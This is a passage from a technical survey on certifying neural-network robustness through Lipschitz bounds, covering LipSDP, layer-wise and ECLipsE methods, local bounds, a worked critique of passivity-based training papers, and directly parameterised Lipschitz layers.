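LipSDP's running time grows quickly with the size of the network. On a nine-core computer, Fazlyab and colleagues needed 5 seconds for one hidden layer of 500 neurons and 735 seconds for one of 3,000, so six times as many neurons took about 140 times as long. They split their largest network, which had 500 layers of 100 neurons, into five-layer pieces, bounded each piece and multiplied the bounds, instead of solving one LMI for all 50,000 neurons. This took 12 minutes, but multiplying the bounds reintroduces the weakness of the product of norms at every cut.

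LipSDP is especially hard to solve for deep networks. *ECLipsE* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2024) estimates that solving it for n hidden layers of m neurons takes on the order of n⁴m⁴ operations, so doubling the number of layers multiplies the work by 16. Memory can run out first, because 50 hidden layers of 1,000 neurons need a matrix with more than 50,000 rows and 2.5 billion entries, nearly all of them zero.

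### Passing a matrix from layer to layer

The zeros suggest a way to divide the problem without multiplying bounds. Pauli, Gramlich and Allgöwer (2024), in *Lipschitz constant estimation for general neural network architectures using control tools*, treat the network as a dynamical system in which the layer number plays the part of time. They assign a symmetric matrix X_k to the output of each layer and require

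Δz_kᵀ X_k Δz_k ≤ Δz_(k−1)ᵀ X_(k−1) Δz_(k−1),

where Δz_k now stands for the whole vector of changes after layer k, and Δz₀ is Δx. The quantity on each side resembles a storage function from the previous section, and it cannot increase from one layer to the next. For a layer with weight matrix W_k and activation slopes between 0 and 1, the requirement follows if the block matrix with rows

(X_(k−1), −W_kᵀΛ_k) and (−Λ_kW_k, 2Λ_k − X_k)

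is positive semidefinite, where Λ_k is a diagonal matrix of that layer's multipliers. The chain starts with X₀ = L²I. It ends at the last layer, which has no activation, with the condition that X_(K−1) − W_KᵀW_K is positive semidefinite. Following the chain from the scores back to the input gives ‖Δy‖² ≤ L²‖Δx‖².

In the example of |x|, taking L = 1 and Λ₁ = I gives a matrix X₁ whose four entries are all 1. This matrix passes on (Δz₁ + Δz₂)² ≤ Δx², exactly the inequality needed at the last layer. A multiple of the identity would limit only the length of (Δz₁, Δz₂), without recording the directions in which the hidden layer can move. The neuron inequalities allow that length to be √2 times |Δx|, and the last layer can stretch it by another √2, so the bound would be 2 again.

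Pauli, Gramlich and Allgöwer proved that, for fully connected networks, the smallest bound L obtainable from the layer-wise conditions equals the one from LipSDP-Neuron, so this division does not loosen the bound. In the terms of the previous section, each layer has a quadratic supply rate, and by their theorem the cross term S can be zero. Aquino and colleagues also impose an LMI on each layer, but they use it to train a network.

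The layer-wise form also works for other kinds of layer, because each kind needs only its own condition linking X_(k−1) to X_k. Pauli, Gramlich and Allgöwer derived such conditions for convolutional layers (which apply the same small set of weights at every position in an image), pooling layers (which average neighbouring values or take their maximum) and residual layers (which add a layer's input to its output). LipSDP must represent a convolution as one huge, mostly zero weight matrix, whereas the layer-wise method describes it as a small system that moves across the image in two directions. This saves a lot of memory but can loosen the bound.

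They measured both effects on convolutional networks with up to 16 layers that take 14 × 14 arrays as input. LipSDP ran out of memory on all but the smallest network, where it gave a smaller bound than the new method but took more than 5,000 times as long. In another test, they merged the conditions for one network's 16 layers into eight, four, two and then one. The bound stayed the same, and using 16 small conditions was faster than using one large one.

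Their results for complete image classifiers show how much the bounds improve on the product of norms. FC-R18 and C-R18 are 18-layer residual networks, the first with fully connected layers and the second with convolutions.

| Network | Data | Accuracy | Product of norms | Layer-wise bound | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | Digits | 99.0% | 423.7 | 201.5 | 126 s |
| 2C2F | Digits | 96.0% | 16.06 | 7.04 | 909 s |
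| FC-R18 | Digits | 97.4% | 443,500 | 7,265 | 59 s |
| C-R18 | Digits | 98.7% | 782 million | 362 million | 98 s |
| LeNet-5 | CIFAR-10 | 61.2% | 4,876 | 3,183 | 152 s |

The bound is 61 times lower for FC-R18 and between 1.5 and 2.3 times lower for the others, but it is not always low enough to be useful. By the margin formula, a margin of 10 certifies an ℓ2 radius of 1.0 for 2C2F and 0.035 for LeNet-5 on digits. For C-R18 the radius is 0.00000002, far less than a change of one grey level in one pixel. Cutting C-R18 into pieces and applying LipSDP to each one lowered the bound to 98 million, but this took over 21 hours and would still certify almost nothing.

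Two larger networks exceeded the computer's memory even with layer-wise conditions, so Pauli, Gramlich and Allgöwer had to split them. For one of these, a CIFAR-10 network with six convolutional layers and 68.4 per cent accuracy, the computation took nearly two and a half hours and gave a bound of 12 million.

### Solving one layer at a time

The layer-wise conditions are small, but a solver still handles all of them together, because each X_k appears in two. Xu and Sivaranjani removed this link as well. Their method, ECLipsE, works forward through the network and fixes each layer's multipliers before moving on. It starts with M₀ = I and computes

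M_i = Λ_i − ¼ Λ_i W_i M_(i−1)⁻¹ W_iᵀ Λ_i

for each hidden layer. Apart from scaling by L², M_i is the largest X_i that the layer's condition allows. The final bound is L² = ‖W_K M_(K−1)⁻¹ W_Kᵀ‖. If every M_i is positive definite, this L is valid whatever multipliers the method has chosen, so a poor choice can make the bound loose but never wrong.

The full version of ECLipsE chooses each Λ_i by solving a small SDP that minimises the next layer's amplification. Its running time is on the order of nm⁴, so doubling the depth doubles the work. A simpler version, ECLipsE-Fast, solves no SDPs. It uses a single multiplier for each whole layer, given by the formula λ_i = 2/‖W_i M_(i−1)⁻¹ W_iᵀ‖, and its running time is on the order of nm³.

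ECLipsE-Fast and full ECLipsE give different bounds for the function |x|. The ECLipsE-Fast formula gives λ₁ = 2/2 = 1, and M₁ then has ¾ on the diagonal and ¼ elsewhere. The final step gives L² = 2, so ECLipsE-Fast proves a bound of about 1.41, between the product of norms and the true constant. Its formula for λ₁ doesn't use the second weight matrix, so the choice of λ₁ can't reflect the fact that the second layer adds the two neurons' outputs. Full ECLipsE uses that matrix to raise λ₁ towards 2, and its bound approaches 1.

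Xu and Sivaranjani compared the methods with LipSDP on random ReLU networks, using a laptop and a 15-minute limit. The table gives the bound, with the time in seconds in brackets.

| Layers × neurons per layer | Product of norms | LipSDP-Neuron | ECLipsE | LipSDP-Layer | ECLipsE-Fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 × 80 | 4.02 | 3.077 (303) | 3.078 (28) | 3.531 (125) | 3.544 (0.05) |
| 50 × 40 | 260.8 | 137.0 (499) | 137.4 (28) | 190.5 (216) | 191.7 (0.04) |
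| 100 × 100 | 95.3 | Not finished | 57.7 (189) | Not finished | 74.6 (0.19) |

Fixing the multipliers one layer at a time makes the bounds only slightly less accurate here. ECLipsE's bounds are within half a per cent of LipSDP-Neuron's, and ECLipsE-Fast's are within one per cent of LipSDP-Layer's while running thousands of times faster. On digit classifiers with three layers of 100 to 400 neurons, all the methods gave similar bounds.

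The full version is still slow on wide networks and did not finish within 30 minutes on 50 layers of 300 neurons. ECLipsE-Fast handled 50 layers of 1,000 neurons in under 16 seconds, but its bound was 91 per cent of the product of norms, so it would enlarge a certified radius by only about a tenth. The networks were random, with four inputs and one output, and Xu and Sivaranjani had scaled each layer's norm to between 0.4 and 1.8 to keep the numbers manageable. The bounds are therefore a weaker guide to real classifiers than the run times are.

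Later work builds on the layer-wise approach. *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (2026) describes semidefinite programming as a leading efficient method for verifying Lipschitz bounds and uses it as its main comparison. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026) uses ECLipsE and related methods for networks inside feedback loops, partly because the memory these methods need does not grow with network depth.

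### Bounds that hold only in a region

All these bounds are global. They allow every neuron the full range of slopes, although near a given image many neurons' slopes cover only part of that range. *Certifying Incremental Quadratic Constraints for Neural Networks via Convex Optimization* (Hashemi, Ruths and Fazlyab, 2020) adapts LipSDP to a limited region of inputs, such as all images within ε of x in the ℓ∞ norm.

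The method first computes a range for the input to each neuron by carrying linear upper and lower bounds from the input region through the network. It then uses these ranges to narrow the slope limits. A tanh neuron whose input stays between 1 and 2 has slopes between 0.07 and 0.42, instead of between 0 and 1. A ReLU has slope exactly 1 if its input stays positive and exactly 0 if its input stays negative. In both ReLU cases the neuron inequality becomes an equation, so its multiplier may have either sign, which gives the solver more freedom. Only ReLUs whose input range includes zero keep the limits 0 and 1.

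The network ReLU(−ReLU(x)) shows how much this can help. The input to its second ReLU is never positive. Once the computed range confirms this, the second ReLU's slope is known to be 0, so the local bound is also 0, whereas LipSDP's global bound cannot go below 1.

The LMI then has the same form as before, with the narrower limits. Hashemi and colleagues state their theorem for any quadratic inequality in Δx and Δy, not only a Lipschitz bound, so the same computation can certify the sector, passivity or gain conditions of the previous section over a region.

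A local bound cannot certify a radius larger than the region where it holds. If the bound holds only for changes up to 0.02, it cannot certify a radius of 0.05, however small the bound is, because it does not cover a change of 0.03. Enlarging the region allows a larger radius but also widens the neurons' input ranges and raises the bound. Hashemi and colleagues therefore search for the region radius ε at which the certified radius also equals ε.

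They did this for one digit image and a ReLU network with three hidden layers of 100, 50 and 50 neurons. The local Lipschitz bound was 6.75, against 14.38 for the global one. Using the local bound raised the certified ℓ∞ radius from 0.028 to 0.059, or from 7 to 15 grey levels. The network had been through certified training at a radius of 0.05, which only the local certificate exceeds. The gain will differ for other images.

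Computing the larger local radius gives up much of the speed of a global certificate, because it takes a new SDP for every image and every ε tried in the search, whereas a global bound takes one per network. The gain also shrinks as the region grows. In experiments on random tanh networks, the local bound rose towards the global one as ε increased, because the neurons' input ranges came to include the points where tanh is steepest.

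*ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) reduces the computation needed for local bounds by combining the two ideas. It gives every neuron its own slope limits for the region, then works through the network layer by layer. For small enough regions, its bounds approach the norm of the network's matrix of slopes at the image, and no valid local bound can be lower. But a region that small can certify only an equally small radius, so a useful certificate needs a wider region and therefore a higher bound.

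## Passivity conditions as a training method, and what they prove

The matrix inequalities in the last section bound a network that is already trained. A designer can also build such conditions into training, so that the finished network comes with a certificate. Rahnama and colleagues proposed a way to do this with the passivity indices δ and ν in a 2019 preprint, and Aquino and colleagues, including Rahnama, revised it in a 2022 letter. Both papers report better accuracy under attack than ordinary training gives, and both claim mathematical guarantees. Most of the preprint's guarantees are false, and the letter's are weaker than a much simpler bound. The counterexamples and recalculated figures below appear in neither paper, so each comes with the arithmetic needed to reproduce it.

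### From a weak attacker to a condition on every layer

Rahnama, Nguyen and Raff (2019) first presented the idea in a workshop paper, *Connecting Lyapunov Control Theory to Adversarial Attacks*. They considered an attacker who adds the same number to every input value, and acknowledged that defending against such an attacker has little practical importance. They added a penalty to the training loss to encourage every layer to have a positive ν, which for this attacker means that the layer's weights must add up to more than a set amount. In their tests on regression problems, no output change exceeded the bound they had derived.

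However, the bound doesn't follow from the condition. A positive ν sets a minimum on how strongly a layer responds, but no maximum. Three layers that each multiply their input by 100 all satisfy the condition with ν = 1, and their combined gain is a million. With permitted constants (ε = 2, β = 1 and ρ = 0.3 in the paper's notation), the formula limits the same gain to 0.65. The proof shows only that some suitable ε exists, but the formula leaves ε free to choose.

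The preprint allows any attack of limited ℓ2 length and adds the output index δ. Each layer now has to satisfy

Δu·Δy − δ‖Δy‖² − ν‖Δu‖² ≥ 0

for every pair of inputs. The designer chooses a δ and a ν for each layer, converts them into a cap on the spectral norm of that layer's weight matrix, and trains the network under these caps. A composition rule then combines the layers' indices into one pair for the whole network, and that pair bounds how far the scores can move.

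Aquino and colleagues replaced the first step with an LMI. For a layer y = φ(Wu + b) whose activation has slopes between α and β, let m = (α + β)/2 and p = αβ. The layer has indices δ and ν if the block matrix with rows

(Λ − δI, ½I − mΛW) and (½I − mWᵀΛ, pWᵀΛW − νI)

is positive semidefinite for some diagonal matrix Λ of non-negative multipliers. The terms without Λ come from the passivity condition, and the terms with Λ come from the neuron inequalities. The S-procedure joins the two, as it does in LipSDP, and the proof is sound.

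Aquino and colleagues make a reasonable case for this approach. A designer can use δ and ν to set the sector's upper and lower slopes separately, which a Lipschitz bound does not allow, and so look for a better balance between accuracy and robustness. Each layer has its own condition, so deeper networks do not require one huge matrix. The method also handles convolutions by treating them as large structured matrices. Aquino and colleagues also say, as many papers do not, that the method assumes some margin between classes, because if two classes lie very close together, even a tiny change in the output can alter the label.

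### Capping the spectral norm

Even a small LMI for each layer makes training slow, because a solver has to run again as the weights change, so both papers cap ‖W‖ instead. Power iteration estimates this norm with little computation. It starts with a random vector, then repeatedly multiplies it by W and Wᵀ and rescales it to length one. The vector turns towards the direction that W stretches most, and the stretch in that direction is the spectral norm. The training program can then shrink W or add a penalty to the loss whenever the norm is above the cap.

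Rahnama and colleagues use the cap

‖W‖ ≤ 1/δ² + 2|ν|/δ.

For δ = 0.90 and ν = 0.27 this is 1.23 + 0.60 = 1.83. The condition in the 2022 letter is

‖W‖ ≤ (1/m) · (1 − (δ + ½)(1 − pσ²)/(δ − ν)), with pσ² ≤ 1,

where σ² is the smallest eigenvalue of WᵀW.

Spectral-norm caps are a sensible defence even without the passivity argument. The combined gain of three layers is at most the product of their norms, so capping each norm at 1.83 limits the gain to 1.83³, or 6.13, and the margin formula converts that bound into a certified radius. The passivity argument is therefore useful only if it proves something that the product of the caps does not.

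### Why a small norm cannot make a layer passive

No cap on the spectral norm can guarantee passivity, because W and −W have the same norm. For example, the function y = −0.5u is not passive, though its norm of 0.5 is well under the cap of 1.83. A layer whose weights are all zero satisfies any cap, but it fails the passivity condition with ν = 0.27. Its output never changes, so the left side of the condition is −0.27‖Δu‖², which is negative for every nonzero change in the input.

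The error in the preprint's proof is one of direction. For any two vectors and any positive δ,

Δu·Δy ≤ ‖Δu‖²/(2δ) + δ‖Δy‖²/2.

Substituting this into the passivity condition shows that a layer with indices δ and ν must satisfy

‖Δy‖² ≤ (1/δ² − 2ν/δ)‖Δu‖².

Rahnama and colleagues replace Δu·Δy with the larger expression on the right and −ν with |ν|, then choose a cap that keeps the result non-negative. But that result is only an upper bound, so the original quantity can still be negative. Their argument shows that every layer with these indices has a limited norm, but they use it as if it proved the converse.

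Replacing −ν with |ν| also reverses the effect of a positive ν. Increasing ν lowers the permitted gain in the correct inequality but raises it in the preprint's. The proof ends with a bound on ‖W‖², but the theorem states the same bound for ‖W‖. A bound of 1.83 on ‖W‖² limits ‖W‖ to 1.35, not 1.83.

### Indices that no image classifier can have

The preprint assigns its first digit classifier the indices δ = 0.89 and ν = 0.28. By the sector formula, the slopes are then 0.530 and 0.594, which means

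‖Δy − 0.562Δu‖ ≤ 0.032‖Δu‖.

However the attacker changes the image, the change in the scores must be almost exactly 56 per cent of the change in the pixels, in the same direction. A network that met this condition would output a dimmed copy of the image. A classifier has to do nearly the opposite, because it should give the same scores to thousands of different pictures of a seven.

The layer sizes rule out these indices. The digit classifier takes 784 pixels, and its layers have 50, 20 and 10 neurons. A weight matrix with 784 columns and 50 rows sends at least 734 independent directions to zero. If Δu lies in one of these directions, the first layer's output doesn't change and neither do the scores. The passivity condition then becomes −ν‖Δu‖² ≥ 0, which is false for any positive ν. Every layer in this network has fewer outputs than inputs, so none can have the positive ν that the preprint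 assigns to it.

Rahnama and colleagues added zeros in the workshop paper so that Δu·Δy could be computed for layers whose input and output differ in size, and wrote that this did not affect their results. Padding can't help when ν is positive, because an input change that the layer ignores still gives a Δy of zero after padding. When ν is negative, padding is harmless because it doesn't change the norm of either vector, so a gain bound proved for the padded layer also holds for the original. The letter sets S = ½I and does not discuss unequal sizes, but its experiments use a negative ν, so padding every layer to the width of the widest one would be enough.

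The letter's LMI correctly excludes most positive values of ν. For ReLU, p is zero, so the lower right block of the matrix is −νI, which is positive semidefinite only if ν is zero or negative. If ν is zero, the off-diagonal block must also be zero, so ΛW = I and W is a diagonal matrix with positive entries. A ReLU layer that mixes its inputs therefore needs a negative ν. For leaky ReLU, ν can be positive, but only if every change of input changes the layer's output.

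### How the layers' indices combine

Suppose that every layer did have the indices the designer chose. Let z₀ be the change in the network's input and z_i the change after layer i. The layer conditions add up to

Σ (z_(i−1)·z_i − δ_i‖z_i‖² − ν_i‖z_(i−1)‖²) ≥ 0.

The whole network of n layers has indices δ and ν if z₀·z_n − δ‖z_n‖² − ν‖z₀‖² is always at least this sum. For two layers, the difference between that expression and the sum is a quadratic form with this matrix.

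| | z₀ | z₁ | z₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **z₀** | ν₁ − ν | −½ | ½ |
| **z₁** | −½ | δ₁ + ν₂ | −½ |
| **z₂** | ½ | −½ | δ₂ − δ |

If the matrix is positive semidefinite, the network has the indices δ and ν. Each additional layer adds a row with the sum δ_i + ν_(i+1) on the diagonal, while the entries of ½ stay in the two far corners.

Rahnama and colleagues print the negative of this matrix and require it to be negative definite, which is correct. Aquino and colleagues print δ₁ − ν₂ in the middle, where the derivation gives −δ₁ − ν₂. If the δs are positive, the misprint is safe because it makes the requirement stricter. But it also means ν₂ must exceed δ₁, which no ReLU layer can achieve. The letter does not list the layer indices used in its experiments, so a reader can't tell from it which sign the calculation used.

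The preprint has the right matrix but breaks the rule in its own examples. In a positive semidefinite matrix, the product of two diagonal entries must be at least the square of the entry that links them. For the first and last rows, this means

(ν₁ − ν)(δ_n − δ) ≥ ¼.

Rahnama and colleagues choose network indices very close to those of the end layers, usually just below them. An appendix gives a three-layer network with layer indices (δ, ν) of (0.92, 0.27), (0.78, 0.32) and (1.08, 0.23), and they claim (1.0, 0.24) for the whole network. The network's ν is 0.03 below the first layer's, and its δ is 0.08 below the last layer's. The product of these differences is 0.0024, about a hundredth of what the rule requires, yet they describe the matrix as positive definite. The product is even smaller for the other networks whose indices they list.

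The claimed result is false as well as unproven, as a counterexample shows. Three functions that multiply their input by 0.55, 0.65 and 0.45 satisfy the three layer conditions, each by a narrow margin. Applied in sequence, they multiply the input by 0.161, but indices of (1.0, 0.24) require a slope between 0.4 and 0.6. So even if training had given every layer its intended indices, the network would not have had the indices claimed in the paper.

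Even a correct composition rule can give a looser bound on the network's gain. For two layers with indices (2, −1) and (1.5, −1), the sector formula gives gains of at most 1 and 1.215, so the network's gain is at most 1.22. The matrix rule allows the network indices (1, −1.5), because the matrix is then positive semidefinite, with diagonal ½, 1 and ½. The sector formula gives a gain bound of 1.82 for these indices. The best pair the rule allows for these layers gives about 1.77.

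This happens with any indices. A layer that multiplies its input by its own upper slope satisfies its condition. A chain of such layers multiplies its input by the product of the upper slopes, and a valid rule has to cover this chain, so it cannot certify a gain below that product. For a ReLU or leaky ReLU layer, the upper slope proved by the letter's LMI is at least ‖W‖, because the LMI allows every neuron a slope of 1. Passivity indices combined in this way therefore never give a lower gain bound than multiplying the spectral norms, which is the simplest certificate.

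The layer-wise method of Pauli and colleagues avoids this loss because it passes a full matrix from layer to layer instead of two numbers.

### The output bounds in the 2019 experiments

Rahnama and colleagues tested their guarantee by measuring how far PGD moved the digit classifiers' scores. By their corollary, the output changes by at most √c · ε, where c = 1/δ² + 2ν/δ and ε is the ℓ2 length of the attack. For δ = 0.89 and ν = 0.28, c is 1.89 and √c is 1.375. The bounds they print next to the measurements are larger than this formula gives.

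| ε | Mean output change measured | Bound as printed | Bound from the corollary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.244 | 0.435 | 0.138 |
| 0.2 | 0.490 | 0.615 | 0.275 |
| 0.3 | 0.736 | 0.753 | 0.413 |

The printed bounds equal √(c · ε), with the attack length ε wrongly inside the square root, which makes them too large when ε is below 1. The correct bounds are far below the measured average changes, so at least some images change by more than the bound. The average changes for the other two networks in the comparison are also above the corollary's bound, by 54 to 58 per cent.

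Rahnama and colleagues observe that the measurements never exceed their bounds but come closer to them as ε grows. The misplaced square root explains both observations. When ε doubles, the measured change also doubles, but the printed bound grows only by a factor of 1.41. For the first network, the measured change would overtake the bound at ε = 0.31, just beyond the strongest attack in the comparison.

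The caps can explain the measurements through the ordinary product of norms. Each of this network's three layers had a cap of 1.83. If the caps applied to the norms, the gain is at most 6.13. If they applied to the squares of the norms, as the proof suggests, it is at most 2.48. The measured average of 2.44 to 2.45 is within both limits. Without any regularisation, the average was about 12, so the caps usefully made the scores roughly five times less sensitive to the attack.

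The preprint's appendices contain the proofs and parameter tables but no corrections of these errors. Rahnama and colleagues published the paper at CVPR, a computer-vision conference, in 2020, and still described the bounds as "empirically tight" in that version's abstract.

### What the 2022 condition certifies

Unlike the preprint's cap, the norm condition in the letter implies the stated sector, but only when ν is smaller than δ, a requirement the theorem omits. For example, for a ReLU layer with δ = 0.1 and ν = 1, the formula permits a norm of 3.33, although the LMI excludes every positive ν for such a layer.

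The guarantee is much weaker than it looks. Take a ReLU layer with δ = 1 and ν = −1. Then m = ½ and p = 0, and the condition is

‖W‖ ≤ 2 × (1 − 1.5/2) = 0.5.

A layer that meets the condition lies in the sector with slopes −0.618 and 1.618, so its certified gain is 1.62. But a ReLU layer with a norm of 0.5 has a gain of at most 0.5, so the sector bound is more than three times as large as the bound from the norm alone.

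This happens for every choice of indices. A norm cap of g allows the layer to act as −g times its input, so the sector's lower slope must be −g or less. The two slopes add to 1/δ, so the upper slope is at least g + 1/δ. A designer who enforces a sector through a norm cap therefore always certifies a higher gain than the cap gives directly.

The LMI is less conservative than the norm condition. For a single ReLU neuron with weight w and the same δ and ν, the LMI has a solution for every w between −0.618 and 1.618, which is exactly the range of slopes in the sector. For example, the multiplier 1.4 works for w = 1.6. The norm condition holds only for w between −0.5 and 0.5. Aquino and colleagues called the norm bound "equivalent" to the LMI in the abstract of a 2021 preprint of the letter. In the published version, they correctly call it "sufficient" and say that this simpler condition is more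 conservative.

The norm condition never proves passivity, because it ignores direction. For ReLU, or any activation with positive slopes, it can hold only if ν is −½ or lower. The letter also suggests that leaky ReLU may be more robust than ReLU, because its non-zero p makes the condition easier to satisfy. But p appears only in the product pσ², so it has no effect in a layer with fewer outputs than inputs, where σ is zero. In such a layer, the larger m of leaky ReLU makes the cap tighter. For δ = 0.4 and ν = −2, the cap is 1.14 for a leaky ReLU that multiplies negative inputs by 0.1, and 1.25 for ReLU.

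Aquino and colleagues chose these last two indices for their networks and give the corresponding sector as roughly −0.215 to 0.465. Their slope formula instead gives −1.31 to 3.81, since the two slopes are (1 − √(1 + 3.2))/0.8 and (1 + √(1 + 3.2))/0.8. The printed slopes match δ = 4 and ν = −0.4, which suggests an error in entering the numbers. The printed sector makes the certified gain look eight times smaller than it is. For a margin of 1, the margin formula gives a certified radius of 0.19, whereas the printed sector would give 1.52.

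The losses compound across layers. Under the corrected composition rule, three ReLU layers can reach δ = 0.4 and ν = −2 with, for example, the indices (2.21, −1.29), (2.21, −1.5) and (1.11, −1.5). The norm condition then caps the layers' norms at 0.45, 0.54 and 0.77. Multiplying these caps bounds the network's gain at 0.19, about a twentieth of the 3.81 that the passivity indices certify.

### Accuracy under attack

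The accuracy measurements don't depend on any of these proofs. Rahnama and colleagues ran the widest set, using 100-step PGD and a one-step gradient attack with ℓ2 lengths from 0.1 to 0.4. In a 32 × 32 colour photograph, a change of length 0.4 spread evenly over all the values shifts each by less than two levels out of 255. These lengths are not comparable with ℓ∞ limits of the same numerical size in earlier sections, because an ℓ∞ limit of 0.3 on a digit image allows an ℓ2 length of up to 8.4.

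On handwritten digits, the network with δ = 0.89 kept 96.6 per cent accuracy under PGD at ε = 0.1 and 93.3 per cent at 0.3. The best network trained with weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, had 92.7 and 90.1 per cent. This comparison did not include a network trained without a penalty. A separate test did include one, using Carlini and Wagner's attack, which looks for the smallest change that flips the label. At the attack's stronger setting, the network without a penalty had 38.2 per cent accuracy, the one with δ = 0.89 had 37.5, and the best of the capped networks had 47.0.

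For CIFAR-10, Rahnama and colleagues trained AlexNet classifiers with and without adversarial training. These are their accuracies under PGD.

| Training | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 | ε = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 73.0% | 60.8% | 36.7% |
| Norm caps (δ = 0.90, ν = 0.27) | 73.1% | 67.2% | 50.4% |
| Adversarial training | 74.1% | 69.1% | 57.3% |
| Norm caps and adversarial training | 73.7% | 69.8% | 64.3% |

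The caps make almost no difference against the weakest attack but add nearly 14 points against the strongest. Adversarial training alone does better than the caps alone, and the combination does best at ε = 0.4, which is a good reason to use them together.

Some of the other baselines are too weak for a useful comparison. When Rahnama and colleagues combined adversarial training with weight decay on CIFAR-10, accuracy under PGD was 10.0 per cent at every attack strength. Random guessing among ten classes would score the same, so the training had evidently failed.

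The method was also tested on larger networks. On photographs of house numbers, residual networks with caps had 48.6 and 48.8 per cent accuracy under PGD at ε = 0.4, compared with 43.1 per cent for ordinary training. On ImageNet, under only the weak one-step attack, a 50-layer residual network with caps had 61 per cent accuracy at ε = 0.1 and 38 per cent at ε = 0.4, compared with 57 and 34 per cent. None of these evaluations used an attack adapted to the defence, although there is no obvious reason to suspect that norm caps mask gradients.

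### Separate caps or one cap for every layer

Earlier spectral-norm methods used the same cap in every layer, often 1. Rahnama and colleagues argue that this restricts the network too much, and that choosing δ and ν layer by layer gives better results. They tested this on CIFAR-10 with three uniform caps. The third column below is the product of each network's five caps, which the preprint does not calculate. The last column is for PGD at ε = 0.4.

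| Network | Caps | Product | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1.0 | 1 | 44% | 41.9% |
| Uniform | 1.6 | 10.5 | 68% | 52.2% |
| Uniform | 2.0 | 32 | 74% | 50.0% |
| Separate (δ = 0.89, ν = 0.28) | 1.59 to 2.81 | 22.2 | 74% | 52.3% |

A uniform cap of 1 clearly reduces accuracy too much in this setting. Separate caps have only a small advantage over the other two uniform caps. The network with separate caps matches the accuracy of the one with a uniform cap of 2.0 on unaltered images and is 2.3 points more accurate under attack. It also has a lower product of caps, which by itself should make it less sensitive. A control with the same product, about 22, would need a uniform cap of about 1.86 across the five layers, but Rahnama and colleagues did not test one. The other two networks with separate caps also have products close to 22. The results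 therefore don't show whether the distribution of the caps matters or only their product.

The theory didn't determine the separate caps either. For the network in the last row, the final layer has δ = 0.90 and ν = 0.27. The preprint's formula then permits a cap of at most 1.83, but the cap used was 2.81. A second network in the comparison also exceeds its final-layer limit, with a cap of 3.14 where the formula gives 2.14. Setting a different cap for each layer may still be useful, since some layers probably need larger weights than others. But a designer can do that with an ordinary product of norms, by choosing any caps whose product is small enough.

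### Experiments in the 2022 letter

Aquino and colleagues trained a three-layer classifier for handwritten digits and an AlexNet for CIFAR-10, both with leaky ReLU. They chose δ = 0.4 and ν = −2 because these values had given the best results on the digit network. They derived indices for each layer and used the norm condition as the cap. They attacked the networks with FGSM and PGD at strengths from 0.1 to 0.5, and compared them with networks trained ordinarily and networks trained with weight decay.

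The accuracies appear only as curves in two figures. The curves show an improvement on both datasets that grows with attack strength, as in the 2019 experiments. The letter omits the norm used to measure attack strength, so readers can't compare these results with others. It also includes no network with adversarial training and none with norm caps chosen without passivity. Including a network with such caps would have shown whether the dissipativity analysis leads to better caps than simple tuning does.

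The letter also reports no certified radii and no certified accuracy, although a gain bound and the margins on the test images would have been enough to calculate both. Its experiments therefore show only that the networks did better against two known attacks, which is the same type of evidence that supports any empirical defence.

Neither paper checked whether its trained networks had the indices assigned to them. For the preprint, finding two different images with the same scores would have refuted a positive ν. A verifier can also do the check. For neural networks that control machines, *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training* (2026) defines dissipativity only on bounded sets of states and inputs, so that the verifier α,β-CROWN can test the condition on the trained controller.

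## Networks built to satisfy a certificate

Nobody checked whether the trained networks in the last section met their passivity conditions. A designer can make this check unnecessary by computing the weights from a formula that returns only values that satisfy the certificate. The network then satisfies it during and after training.

### From a constraint to a formula

An ordinary gradient step can move the weights outside the set that an LMI allows. Earlier methods pulled the weights back into the set after each step, or added a penalty that rises steeply near its edge. In *Direct Parameterization of Lipschitz-Bounded Deep Networks*, Wang and Manchester (2023) report that both approaches become a bottleneck at around 1,000 neurons.

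In a direct parameterisation, the program stores unconstrained numbers θ and computes the weights as W = Φ(θ), where Φ is differentiable and its output satisfies the condition for every θ. For example, if a layer has a single weight w, setting w = sin θ keeps it between −1 and 1. If the loss keeps falling as w rises to 3, gradient descent on θ moves w up to 1 and stops there. The chain rule gives the gradient with respect to θ, so standard optimisers work unchanged. For fully connected layers, as Brau and colleagues note, the program can compute W once after training and store it, and the finished network then takes no more computation to run than an ordinary one.

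### A residual layer and its proof

Araujo, Havens and colleagues published one such layer in 2023 and called it SLL, for SDP-based Lipschitz layer. It adds a correction to its own input:

h(x) = x − 2θD⁻¹σ(θᵀx + b).

Here θ is any matrix without a zero column, σ is an activation with slopes between 0 and 1, and D is the diagonal matrix whose i-th diagonal entry d_i is the sum of the absolute values in row i of θᵀθ.

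The formula follows from the LMI. Wang and Manchester start from a layer x + Gσ(θᵀx + b) with an unknown matrix G. For a Lipschitz bound of 1, the S-procedure requires the block matrix with rows

(0, −G − θΛ) and (−Gᵀ − Λθᵀ, 2Λ − GᵀG)

to be positive semidefinite for some diagonal Λ. The corner is zero because passing x on unchanged already uses up the whole bound of 1. A positive semidefinite matrix with a zero block on its diagonal must have zeros beside that block too, so G = −θΛ. Writing Λ as 2D⁻¹ gives the layer above. The remaining block is 4D⁻¹ − 4D⁻¹θᵀθD⁻¹, which is positive semidefinite exactly when D − θᵀθ is.

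A direct proof needs only the neuron inequality. For two inputs that differ by Δx, let Δv = θᵀΔx be the change entering the activations and Δz the change leaving them. The output changes by Δh = Δx − 2θD⁻¹Δz, and therefore

‖Δh‖² = ‖Δx‖² − 4ΔvᵀD⁻¹Δz + 4ΔzᵀD⁻¹θᵀθD⁻¹Δz.

If D − θᵀθ is positive semidefinite, replacing θᵀθ with D can only increase the last term, which becomes 4ΔzᵀD⁻¹Δz. This gives

‖Δh‖² ≤ ‖Δx‖² − 4 Σ Δz_i(Δv_i − Δz_i)/d_i.

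Every term of the sum is non-negative by the neuron inequality, so ‖Δh‖ ≤ ‖Δx‖.

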